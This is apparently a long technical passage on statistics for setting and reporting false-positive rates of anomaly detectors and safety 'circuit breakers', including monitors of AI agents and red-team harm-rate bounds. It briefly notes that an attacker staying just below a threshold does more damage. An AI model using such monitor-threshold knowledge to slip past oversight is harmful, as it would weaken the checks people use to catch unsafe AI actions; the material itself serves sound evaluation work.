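*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proves a guarantee for the particular calibration set in hand, where earlier work gave one only on average over calibration sets, and states the exact condition under which it holds. With 1,000 calibration units, a conformal rule set to 1% guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that the true FPR is below about 1.6%. To certify 1%, the operator has to set the rule to 0.5%, which again puts the threshold at the fifth largest score. Vovk also gives a simpler condition based on Hoeffding's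 inequality, but it requires about 15,000 calibration units to certify a 1% budget.

If the threshold is set at the fifth largest of 1,000 healthy scores, exchangeability alone guarantees an average FPR of at most 0.5%. By Markov's inequality, the chance of an FPR above 1% is then at most 50%. If the scores are also independent draws, that chance is 2.9%.

The average guarantee can also mislead when a monitor combines evidence from many units. Fisher's method adds the logarithms of the p-values and raises an alarm if the total is too extreme. It assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values share one calibration set, so an unlucky set shifts them all in the same direction. Bates and colleagues calculate that if a monitor combines three times as many healthy units as the calibration set contains, a nominal 5% false-alarm rate becomes 20.5% for large samples. With still more units, it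 approaches 50%. They derive a corrected threshold and construct p-values that are valid, with stated confidence, for the particular calibration set used.

Those p-values are valid for all budgets at once. An operator who may change the budget after seeing the calibration scores needs this, because the binomial rule's guarantee holds only for a rank chosen beforehand. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality also covers all thresholds, but it is too loose for a strict breaker. With 1,000 units and 95% confidence, it guarantees only that the true FPR is within 4.3 percentage points of the observed rate.

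### The same rule in older statistics

Tong and colleagues developed their version of the certified rule for Neyman–Pearson classification, which minimises misses subject to an upper limit on the FPR, instead of minimising total errors as an ordinary classifier does. Their method splits the healthy examples in half and trains any scoring method on one half together with the anomalous examples. It then scores the other half and sets the threshold with the binomial formula above. A developer can repeat this with several random splits and combine the resulting classifiers by vote.

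*Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still uses this method, with defaults of 10% for both the false-positive budget and the tolerated probability of exceeding it. These defaults require only 22 healthy units, but they are much too loose for most breakers.

The threshold step needs no anomalous examples, so it works equally well for a pure anomaly detector. But it does not reduce misses, which depend on the quality of the score. The FPR guarantee in *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) requires a minimum number of held-out healthy examples but no minimum amount of data for training the score, although the training data affect how many anomalies the detector misses.

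The statistics behind the rule date back to 1941, when Samuel Wilks worked out the sample sizes needed for tolerance limits. An upper tolerance limit is a value that, with a stated confidence, is at or above at least a given share of a population. A certified threshold is an upper tolerance limit for healthy scores, and Vovk shows that the guarantee for the specific calibration set used follows from the classical theory of tolerance limits.

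### The smallest usable calibration set

The strictest threshold that the rule can choose is the largest calibration score. Its FPR exceeds α only if all m scores fall outside the top α of healthy units, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. For this to be at most δ, the calibration set needs

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For 95% confidence, this is roughly three divided by the budget. The table also gives the highest confidence that 150 calibration units can provide.

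| Budget | Units needed, 95% confidence | Units needed, 99% confidence | Highest confidence with 150 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 44 | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 149 | 228 | 95.2% |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 77.9% |
| 0.5% | 598 | 919 | 52.9% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 13.9% |

If a machine is checked once a minute and should average at most one false trip a year, the formula requires about 1.6 million independent healthy checks, which take three years of running to collect.

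If the calibration set is too small, the rule should not return a threshold. With the threshold set at the largest of 150 healthy scores, the false-positive rate has an 86% chance of exceeding a 0.1% budget. A higher threshold might meet the budget, but showing this would require an assumption about the shape of the tail, because the calibration set has no scores there. The operator can collect more healthy data, loosen the budget, or accept lower confidence.

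Setting a false-positive budget for each group of users takes even more data. In Vovk's example, a rule with a 5% overall error rate is wrong for 10% of men and no women. Separate thresholds could prevent this, but the operator would need at least 299 healthy units from every group to certify a 1% budget for each.

### Industrial inspection with 150 healthy images

In *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, Deng (2026) applied the certified rule to detectors that find production defects in images. One experiment combined three detectors with three kinds of optical imaging. For each combination, Deng used 300 healthy images as the reference set, 150 to set the threshold and 200 to measure the realised FPR, and repeated this with three splits of the data.

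With 150 calibration images, the lowest budget that the rule can certify at 95% confidence is 1.98%. Deng chose 10%, for which the certified threshold is the ninth largest score. The formula for the mean predicts an FPR of 9/151, or 6.0%. The realised rates, averaged over the three splits, ranged from 4.8% to 6.8% across the nine combinations, close to the prediction.

The detection rates were much less stable. One detector had an average AUROC of 0.974 on one kind of image and caught 71% of the small point defects at the certified threshold. Across the three splits, its AUROC varied by only about 0.006, but its detection rate ranged from 45% to 88%. The threshold may not explain all of this variation, because the reference set also changed between splits and there were only 33 of these defects.

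In a second experiment, on photographs of magnetic tiles, Deng tested two detectors on the same three splits, each with 786 healthy test images. Five of the six measured FPRs were between 4.8% and 9.2%, but the sixth was 12.3%, over the 10% budget. The guarantee allows the true FPR to exceed the budget for a small share of calibration sets, but a measured rate that high should occur in fewer than one split in 100 if the assumptions hold. The other detector had an FPR of 6.6% with the same calibration images, so a calibration set that works badly for one detector can be adequate for another.

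Deng considers a 10% FPR suitable for a benchmark or a first screening with human review, but not as a general setting for production. A breaker that halts a production line would need a much lower FPR, and therefore many more than 150 healthy images to set the threshold.

### A web agent with 23 healthy units

Gao's test on ST-WebAgentBench used 23 healthy calibration units, each covering all the runs based on one task template. The rule needs 59 units to certify a 5% budget and 29 to certify a 10% budget. With 23, the lowest budget it can certify is 12.2%.

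Gao therefore set every threshold to infinity, although the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874. The resulting FPR of zero would look like a success in a results table, so Gao reports instead that the rule produced no threshold.

The shortfall was small for the 10% budget. Setting the threshold at the largest of the 23 scores would have met that budget with 91% confidence, but the 5% budget with only 69%. An operator willing to accept 90% confidence could therefore have used that threshold for the 10% budget. The operator would have to decide to accept 90% before seeing how many alarms each threshold produces, or the stated confidence would no longer be reliable.

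### When scores are tied

The exact Beta distribution applies only to continuous scores, but many detectors output rounded ones. Suppose a language model outputs a confidence score that a request is harmful, and 20 of 1,000 healthy calibration requests share the highest score, 0.95. The fifth largest score is then also 0.95, and a breaker that tripped at or above it would stop about 2% of healthy requests, twice the 1% budget.

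Deng proves that the guarantee still holds if the breaker trips only on scores strictly above the threshold. Let q be the lowest score that at most a share α of healthy units exceed. At least a share α of healthy units must then score q or higher, so with confidence of at least 1 − δ, r or more of the calibration scores are at or above q. When that happens, the r-th largest calibration score is also at or above q, and using it as the threshold keeps the FPR within the budget.

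Ties make the true FPR lower than the formula gives, but they also reduce detections. In the example, the breaker would miss every harmful request that the model scored at 0.95. Gao's original code tripped on scores equal to the threshold as well as scores above it. Gao corrected this after the tests, but the correction didn't change any results because no test score equaled a threshold.

### Counting independent units

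The formulas require m independent units, and a large dataset may contain far fewer independent units than records. Umsonst and colleagues tested this by simulation, again aiming for an FPR between 4% and 6% with 95% probability. When they drew 2,180 independent scores, between 2% and 4% of the thresholds missed that range, depending on the distribution. When the scores were successive values of a CUSUM total, which are strongly correlated, 34% of the thresholds missed it.

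They then ran a CUSUM detector for a little over four hours on a small laboratory device with two heaters. This time, they picked the 2,180 calibration scores at random from the whole run, so that few were neighbours, and measured the FPR on the rest. Over 10,000 repetitions, fewer than 5% of the thresholds were outside the range. Random selection clearly helps, but the calibration and test scores came from the same run, so the experiment does not show that the threshold would suit the device on another day.

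Repeated measurements of the same thing don't count as independent samples. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (Thai and Nguyen, 2026) studies inspection systems that have only one to eight healthy images of a new kind of product and borrow a threshold from other products. If the threshold has to work for a new kind of product, each kind counts as one independent sample, however many images it has. Certifying a false-alarm rate of 20% then takes at least 14 kinds, and certifying a rate of 5% takes at least 59.

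Thai and Nguyen had only three or four kinds of product left for certification after using the others to build the score and propose thresholds. Their rule set no threshold in any of the 960 configurations they tried, but these results aren't independent, because every configuration had the same shortage. When they counted images instead of kinds of product, they had 72 to 191 units, and the rule set a threshold in 37% to 60% of cases. Those thresholds are certified only for new images from the same mixture of products, so they offer little assurance for a product new to the system.

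## How to report a small false-positive rate from a limited sample

After fixing the threshold, an operator can run the detector on fresh healthy data and count the false trips. If k of n units trip it, the realised false-positive rate (FPR) is k/n. When k is small, the true FPR can be several times higher or lower, so the operator should also report a confidence interval. A method for computing 95% confidence intervals produces ranges that contain the true rate in about 95% of samples.

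### The Clopper–Pearson interval

If the units are independent and each healthy unit trips the detector with probability p, the number of false trips X follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson interval leaves out any rate at which the observed count would be improbably high or improbably low. For 95% confidence, its limits solve

P(X ≥ k) = 2.5% at the lower limit

P(X ≤ k) = 2.5% at the upper limit

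Suppose a breaker with a false-positive budget of 0.1% trips on 3 of 3,000 healthy tasks. The observed rate is exactly on budget, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%, so the true rate could be anywhere from about a fifth of the budget to almost three times the budget. At a true FPR of 0.29%, the expected count is 8.8 false trips, and three or fewer would occur in only 2.5% of samples. At 0.021%, the expected count is 0.6, and three or more would occur in 2.5% of samples.

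Statistical software computes the limits from the Beta distribution. The lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1), or zero if k is zero, and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

An operator who only wants to show that the FPR is not too high can use a one-sided 95% bound, which puts the whole 5% error probability on the upper side. For 3 false positives in 3,000, the one-sided upper bound is 0.26%, while the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is 0.29%. Both figures are correct, so a report has to state which one it gives.

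### The normal and Wilson intervals

The usual textbook interval treats the observed rate p̂ = k/n as normally distributed:

p̂ ± z·√[p̂(1 − p̂)/n], with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

The Wilson interval also uses a normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one. *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark for language models, uses it for error bars and writes it as

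{p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z·√[(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))/n]} / (1 + z²/n)

| False trips | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson | Normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 in 300 | 0% to 1.22% | 0% to 1.26% | 0% to 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.003% to 0.56% | 0.018% to 0.56% | −0.10% to 0.30% |
| 3 in 3,000 | 0.021% to 0.29% | 0.034% to 0.29% | −0.01% to 0.21% |
| 10 in 10,000 | 0.048% to 0.18% | 0.054% to 0.18% | 0.038% to 0.16% |
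| 100 in 100,000 | 0.081% to 0.12% | 0.082% to 0.12% | 0.080% to 0.12% |

With no false trips in 300 healthy units, the normal interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the detector certainly never trips falsely. With one or three false trips, the interval extends below zero and its upper limit is much too low. By 100 false trips, the three methods give nearly the same interval. NIST, the US standards institute, likewise found no significant difference between three ways of calculating intervals for the error rates of biometric matchers when the datasets were very large.

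Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates. At 100 examples, nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Those true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, but a breaker's FPR is close to zero, where normal intervals do worse. For a true FPR of 0.1% and 1,000 healthy units, 37% of samples have no false trips and give a zero-width interval that misses the true rate. The normal interval therefore contains the true rate only 63% of the time.

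A larger sample can make the normal interval less likely to contain the true rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that, when the true rate is 0.5%, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 units but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The coverage drops because, with 592 units, the interval for exactly one false trip ends just below 0.5% and so misses the true rate, and about 15% of samples have exactly one false trip.

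The bootstrap has the same weakness. It draws many new samples of n units, with replacement, from the observed ones and recalculates the rate each time. If no observed unit tripped the detector, no new sample can contain a false trip, so the interval is again zero to zero. For 3 false trips in 3,000 units, the bootstrap's upper limit is 0.23%, which is also too low.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to Clopper–Pearson, which is usually wider than its stated confidence requires. There is still a good case for using Clopper–Pearson for a breaker because, as Brown and colleagues note, the Wilson interval contains the true rate too rarely when that rate is very close to zero. With 1,000 units and a true FPR just under 0.018%, for example, the Wilson interval contains the true rate only about 84% of the time, because a single false trip puts its lower limit above that rate.

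An error in the lower limit matters little to someone checking a false-positive budget, but the one-sided Wilson upper limit can also be too low. With no false trips in n trials, the nominal 95% Wilson upper limit is about 2.7/n, which provides only 93% confidence. The exact 95% upper limit is about 3/n.

### The rule of three

The exact bound for zero false trips is easy to derive. If the true FPR is p, the chance that n independent healthy units all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

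(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

If n healthy units cause no false trips, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the false-positive rate. For 300 units the bound is 1%, and the exact formula gives 0.99%. The two-sided interval in the table ends at 1.22% because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on the upper side, which replaces the 3 with 3.7.

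Slides by NIST (2015) replace the 3 in the rule of three with 2.3 for 90% confidence, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%. They describe the rule as satisfactory for 30 or more trials. With ten trials, the rule gives a 95% upper bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

The same calculation gives the smallest usable calibration set. An operator needs 299 fresh healthy units, all without a false trip, to show an FPR of at most 1%, and 2,995 to show at most 0.1%.

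### Clean red-team results

Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (July 2026) uses this arithmetic to bound the rate of harmful outputs in tests where evaluators try to make a language model produce them. The paper does not deal with false trips, but the same formulas apply if the trials are independent, because a harmful output among n prompts and a false trip among n healthy units are both rare events in a series of trials.

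Kaur calculates what a clean result would show on test suites of different sizes, including AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, and a 2,100-prompt subset of the multiple-choice suite SafetyBench.

| Result | 95% upper bound | Chance of this result at a true rate of 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 harmful outputs in 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59% | 95% |
| 0 harmful outputs in 2,100 | 0.14% | nearly 0% | 12% | 81% |

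A breaker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of passing 520 healthy requests without a false trip. Its developer might think it had no false-positive problem, although it would stop about 1,000 of every million healthy requests. Likewise, if one prompt in a thousand produces harmful output, a 520-prompt test will find no harmful output more often than not.

Kaur also examines how well a run with no events distinguishes between two possible rates. A run of 520 without an event is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it is very weak evidence for the lower of those two rates. Even a run with one event can favour the lower rate: one event in 520 is nearly seven times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%, because a rate of 1% would usually produce about five.

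Kaur concludes that for very rare harms, no fixed set of prompts of practical size can provide enough evidence. This is much less of a problem when measuring false trips on a busy service. Lowering the 95% upper bound to 0.001% takes about 300,000 healthy units with no false trips, and a service with a million requests a day handles that many in a few hours. The operator can run the detector on live traffic without letting it stop anything, then review only the units that would have tripped it. If anomalies are rare, the total number of requests can stand in for the number of healthy ones. An operator with a few hundred long tasks a month can't collect enough units this way.

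### How many false trips a precise estimate needs

The standard error of an observed rate is √[p(1 − p)/n]. Dividing it by p gives the relative error, which for small rates is approximately

1/√(np) = 1/√(expected number of false trips)

The relative precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of false trips, k. For a 95% margin of ±20% of the estimate, the operator needs 1.96/√k = 0.2, or k = 96. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the operator must test about 100,000 healthy units to expect about 100 false trips.

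| False trips | 95% margin | Units at 1% FPR | Units at 0.1% FPR | Units at 0.01% FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | ±39% | 2,500 | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| 100 | ±20% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 400 | ±10% | 40,000 | 400,000 | 4 million |

*Beyond the Kullback–Leibler divergence* (2026) sets detection thresholds from simulated experiments without a signal, and notes that N simulations cannot resolve rates well below 1/N. Similarly, a hundred healthy recordings cannot distinguish a false-positive rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, because both would usually produce no false trips.

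The TERMon image monitor flagged 1.03% of 8,000 healthy images, or about 82. If the images were independent, the 95% interval is 0.82% to 1.27%, which is consistent with the intended 1%. Claude Code's auto mode had a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 actions, or about 40 false positives, with an interval of 0.29% to 0.54%. Its 17% miss rate is much less certain, although the published percentages alone don't show this. That rate comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so its interval is roughly 8% to 30%.

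Under the "rule of 30" used in biometric testing, when a test produces 30 errors, the true error rate is within 30% of the observed rate with 90% confidence. NIST's slides warn against treating this as an instruction to test until 30 errors occur. Stopping at the 30th error overestimates the rate by about 3% on average, and stopping a circuit-breaker test at the third false trip overestimates it by about 50%.

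Showing that a rate is below a budget takes fewer units than measuring it to within 20%, but a test of the minimum size will reject many good detectors. Suppose the budget is 0.1% and the true FPR is half that. At 95% confidence, a test with 2,995 healthy units allows no false trips, and the detector has only a 22% chance of passing. A test with about 19,400 units allows up to 12 false trips at the same confidence and raises the chance of passing to 82%.

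### Error bars on the detection rate

A true-positive rate at a 1% FPR has two sources of error. The anomalous examples are a sample, and so are the healthy examples that determine where the 1% threshold lies. Li and Yu (2026), in *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves*, separate the two for randomised experiments, where treated and control groups take the place of anomalous and healthy examples. For two independent samples the variances add:

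SE² = TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + r²·α(1 − α)/n₀

Here n₁ is the number of anomalous examples, n₀ the number of healthy ones, α the fixed FPR and r the slope of the ROC curve at that FPR. The slope is the likelihood ratio at the threshold, f₁(t)/f₀(t), and it converts an error in the FPR into an error in the TPR.

The σ = 1 detector has an AUROC of 0.95. At a 1% FPR, its threshold is 2.33 and its TPR is 50%. If the test set has 1,000 healthy and 200 anomalous examples, the anomalous sample contributes a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or 3.5 percentage points, to the measured TPR. Fitting the threshold to the 1,000 healthy scores adds more error, because the true FPR then varies by about 0.31 points. At the threshold, the density of anomalous scores is 0.399 and that of healthy scores is 0.0267, so the ROC curve has a slope of 15 and the TPR varies by 15 times as much as the FPR, or 4.7 points.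 The combined standard error of the TPR is √(3.5² + 4.7²), or 5.9 points.

The healthy sample accounts for 64% of the variance, although it is five times as large as the anomalous sample. Doubling the anomalous examples to 400 would reduce the standard error only to 5.3 points, while increasing the healthy examples from 1,000 to 10,000 would reduce it to 3.8. Healthy data is usually cheaper to collect, so adding more of it is often the better choice.

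The error also depends on the shape of the curve. At the same FPR and sample sizes, the standard error is 6.4 points for the σ = 0.5 detector, whose TPR is 16.5%, and 3.6 points for the σ = 2 detector, whose TPR is 75%. The formula becomes unreliable at lower FPRs. At an FPR of 0.1%, a single score out of the 1,000 healthy scores determines the threshold. Li and Yu find that ordinary estimates of the slope fail in the far tail because it contains too few observations, and they develop a separate estimator for that region.

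If the operator fixed the threshold before the test, the healthy sample does not affect the TPR at that threshold, so its standard error is 3.5 points. The realised FPR has its own interval. Reporting both rates at the fixed threshold is more useful for a working breaker, because that is the threshold it uses.

The supply of anomalous examples then limits how precisely the detection rate can be measured. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) estimates that 100 labelled violations would determine a detection rate near 85% to within about 8.5 points, with a lower bound of 77.8%. It warns that finding 100 may be the main difficulty when violations are rare.

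A comparison of two detectors should use the same examples for both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the difference in scores on each example, then the standard error of the mean difference. If two detectors each have a standard error of 5.9 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is also 5.9 points. Treating the results as independent would give 8.3 points.

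### Correlated healthy units

All the intervals so far assume independent units, but checks from the same task are often correlated. For m checks per task with correlation ρ between them, a standard approximation is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

With ten checks per task and a correlation of 0.1 between checks in the same task, the design effect is 1.9, so the 3,000 checks are equivalent to about 1,580 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 545.

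Miller measured how much grouped questions increase the standard error on language model benchmarks. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and accounting for this grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large, which reduced the effective sample size to about 1,030. On RACE-H, which has 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, the standard error was 1.10 times as large. An operator therefore cannot tell from the number of checks per task how much grouping increases the standard error.

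Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. For correlated data, Kaur recommends reporting both the exact interval for the actual counts and an interval from a model of the correlation, such as the beta-binomial. But a sample with no false trips contains no information about how they cluster, so any value of the correlation ρ is an assumption.

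Counting whole tasks avoids the assumption that checks within a task are independent. If none of 300 independent tasks has a false trip, the FPR per task is at most 1% with 95% confidence. If every task has the same number of checks, the FPR per check cannot be higher than the FPR per task. The 1% bound is ten times as high as the 0.1% that 3,000 independent checks without a false trip would give, but it holds however strongly the checks within a task are correlated.

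When several tasks have false trips, the operator can use a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks, with all their checks, but it works well only when many tasks have false trips. Suppose a sample has 300 tasks of ten checks each, and its only three false trips all come from one task. Resampling the tasks gives an upper limit of 0.30% per check. But one tripped task in 300 is compatible with a rate of up to 1.8% of tasks, and if each tripped task had three false trips, the rate per check would be 0.55%. Bowyer and colleagues also found that intervals based on the normal distribution were too narrow in small samples even after a correction for grouping, while a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage.

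How researchers count results can also make them impossible to interpret. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. If the prompts are independent, the 95% interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users would experience.

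### Data that set the threshold

The calibration set cannot provide evidence about the realised FPR. If a developer sets the threshold at the 10th largest of 10,000 healthy scores, the rate on those scores will be 0.1% for any detector, good or bad, so reporting that figure only repeats the target. *FARE* (2026), on catching providers that secretly replace a certified image generator, calculates that the true FPR is between 0.048% and 0.171% for 95% of such calibration sets.

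Choosing the best of several detectors on the test data causes a similar error. Suppose a developer tests 20 detectors on 300 healthy units, each detector has a true FPR of 1.5%, and their false trips are independent. Each detector has about a 1% chance of producing no false trips, so the chance that at least one produces none is 19%. The developer would then report with 95% confidence that this detector's FPR is below 1%, when it is actually 1.5%. Correcting for the 20 attempts means dividing the 5% error probability by 20, which raises the upper bound for a detector with no false trips on n units from about 3/n to about 6/n.

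*Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) requires algorithms to be compared on data their developers have not seen. A circuit breaker must also be tested on unseen data, and each test set can be used only once. If an operator changes the threshold after seeing the test result, the test set has become calibration data, and the operator needs a new test set.

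Mansfield and Wayman also distinguish between tests on a standard database, in a simulated application and in real use. A reader needs to know which kind of test produced a published FPR, because the interval accounts only for sampling error within that source of data.

### A model reporting line

Published results often lack the numbers needed to calculate an interval. In nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both an exact count of events and an exact number of trials. Miller recommends giving the number of independent groups as well as the number of questions. For a breaker that trips on 3 of 3,000 healthy tasks, a complete report could read:

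> The false-positive budget is 0.1% per task. We fixed the threshold on separate data before the test. The detector tripped falsely on 3 of 3,000 healthy tasks (0.10%; two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval 0.02% to 0.29%). The tasks came from a random sample of production traffic from 1–14 September 2026, with one task from each of 3,000 users. Two reviewers examined every trip. The test does not confirm that the true rate is within budget.

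## Estimating rates beyond the largest healthy score

A set of 10,000 healthy scores is not enough on its own to set a threshold for a false-positive rate (FPR) of one in 100,000. Even if the breaker trips only above the largest score, its true FPR exceeds that target for 90% of calibration sets of this size. Certifying the target with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 healthy scores. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proposes for setting thresholds, is far too loose here because its margin with 10,000 scores is 1.4 percentage points.

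To estimate the false-positive rate at a threshold above the largest healthy score, the operator has to assume something about a region where no healthy scores have been observed. The usual options are to fit a known distribution, to use only the mean and variance, or to assume that the far tail continues the pattern of the highest observed scores.

### Fitting a known distribution

Monitors of industrial control systems often predict each measurement and score the residuals, the differences between measured and predicted values. If p residuals follow a Gaussian distribution, their squared Mahalanobis distance from zero follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. With two residuals, the share of healthy scores above a threshold t is e^(−t/2), so the threshold for any allowed false-positive rate α, however small, is −2 ln α. This gives 6.0 for a rate of 5% and 23.0 for a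 rate of one in 100,000.

Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Moment-Based Anomaly Detection*, warn that such a threshold can cause far more false alarms than intended if the noise is not Gaussian. Suppose the two residuals follow a Laplace distribution instead, which has the same covariance but more extreme values:

| Budget | Chi-squared threshold | True FPR with Laplace residuals | True FPR divided by budget |
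| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 6.0 | 8.0% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 3.8% | 3.8 |
| 0.1% | 13.8 | 1.6% | 16 |
| 0.001% | 23.0 | 0.39% | about 390 |

The same wrong assumption does little harm when the target false-positive rate is 5%, but serious harm when it is one in 100,000. In this example, a sample of 10,000 healthy scores would reveal the mistake, because about 39 would exceed 23.0, whereas the Gaussian model predicts 0.1. A misfit confined to the top hundredth of a percent of scores would be almost undetectable in a sample of that size.

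The Mahalanobis score on a language model's activations has the same weakness. Its inverse covariance matrix "whitens" the activations by removing the correlations between them, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that whitened activations can still be dependent and heavy-tailed. In that paper, the distortion mostly made estimates of rare-event rates too high, so assuming the wrong distribution can also make a threshold too strict.

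### Bounds from the mean and variance

Cantelli's inequality covers every distribution with a given mean μ and standard deviation σ:

P(S ≥ μ + zσ) ≤ 1/(1 + z²)

To keep the right-hand side at or below α, the operator needs z to be at least √((1 − α)/α). For a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, the threshold has to be 31.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.1 for a normal distribution. For one in 100,000, the figures are 316 and 4.3.

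The bound is this loose because it allows for a very odd distribution. In the worst case at 0.1%, one healthy unit in 1,000 scores 31.6 standard deviations above the mean, and all the others share a single score just below the mean. A sample of 10,000 would contain about ten of those extreme scores, so an operator who has seen none can rule out that distribution, but Cantelli's inequality does not use this information.

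Using more moments (averages of powers of the score) tightens the bound. Renganathan and colleagues tested this in simulations that allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 5%. With Gaussian noise, the mean and variance gave a threshold of 10.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.45%. Adding the third and fourth moments lowered the threshold to 9.1 and raised the rate to 1%. With Laplace noise, the same change lowered the threshold from 17.2 to 16.5 and raised the rate from 0.9% to 1%. The bounds held in every case, but the false-alarm rate never exceeded a fifth of the allowed level. Such caution weakens security, because a higher threshold lets an attacker who stays just below it do more damage.

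The guarantee also holds only if the operator knows the moments exactly. Estimates from data have errors, and estimating higher moments requires increasingly large samples. At a false-positive budget of one in 100,000, these errors hardly matter, because the threshold would be 316 standard deviations above the mean and would stop almost nothing.

### The generalised Pareto tail

Extreme value theory uses only the highest healthy scores. The operator picks a high cut-off u, such as the score that 2% of healthy units exceed, and records the excesses, the amounts by which scores above u exceed it. According to the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, for a very wide class of distributions the excesses approach a generalised Pareto distribution as u rises:

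P(S − u > y | S > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β sets the size of a typical excess, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the tail thins out. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential and the formula becomes e^(−y/β). If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and very high scores are much more common than under an exponential tail. If ξ is negative, no healthy score lies beyond u + β/|ξ|. The review *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) compares the theorem to the central limit theorem, under which averages tend towards a normal distribution almost regardless of how the individual values are distributed.

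If k of m healthy scores exceed u, the share that exceeds a higher threshold t is about k/m times the probability above. Setting this share equal to the budget α and solving for t gives

t = u + (β/ξ) × [(αm/k)^(−ξ) − 1]

or, when ξ is zero, t = u + β ln(k/(αm)).

Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, built the SPOT algorithm (Streaming Peaks-Over-Threshold) on this formula. It works as follows:

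1. Collect about 1,000 scores and set u at their 98th percentile, which leaves about 20 excesses.
2. Find the β and ξ that make these excesses most probable, and calculate t.
3. If a new score exceeds t, raise an alarm and leave the score out of all later calculations.
4. If a new score falls between u and t, add its excess to the others, fit β and ξ again and recalculate t.
5. If a new score is at or below u, only add one to m.

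Step 3 keeps anomalies out of the fit, but it also discards every healthy score that caused a false trip. If t starts too low, the fit therefore never includes the scores that would reveal the error. SPOT also assumes that scores are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. A variant, DSPOT, allows for slow drift by first subtracting a moving average of recent normal values.

Siffer and colleagues tested SPOT on streams of 15,000 random values from a normal distribution, aiming for a threshold that 0.1% of values would exceed. Its threshold was close to the correct value of 3.09 and got closer as more data arrived. But about 15 values in each stream lie above 3.09, so by the end the test involved no extrapolation.

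They also ran SPOT on network traffic, looking for scans that flood a network with connection requests. They set the target at one in 10,000 and reported that SPOT caught 86% of the malicious flows with "less than 4%" false positives. These two rates can't be compared directly, because the target applied to 50-millisecond windows, whereas the 4% counted every harmless flow in a flagged window, even when the window really contained an attack. The experiment therefore shows that SPOT can find scans, but not whether it kept to its target.

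Later papers treat the target probability more as a tuning parameter. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) multiplies SPOT's threshold by an extra factor, so the target probability no longer describes the resulting threshold. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits the top 2% of scores to reach a target of 1%, and calls that target "not a guaranteed false-positive rate".

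### From 10,000 scores to one in 100,000

A cut-off at the top 2% of 10,000 healthy scores leaves 200 excesses. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives the standard error of the fitted shape as (1 + ξ)/√k, where ξ is the true shape and k is the number of excesses. If the true shape is zero, the standard error is about 0.07, so 95% of samples give an estimate between about −0.14 and 0.14. The table shows how far above the cut-off each of these shapes puts the threshold, with the scale β set to 1.

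| FPR sought | ξ = −0.14 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.01% | 3.7 | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.001% | 4.7 | 7.6 | 13.6 |
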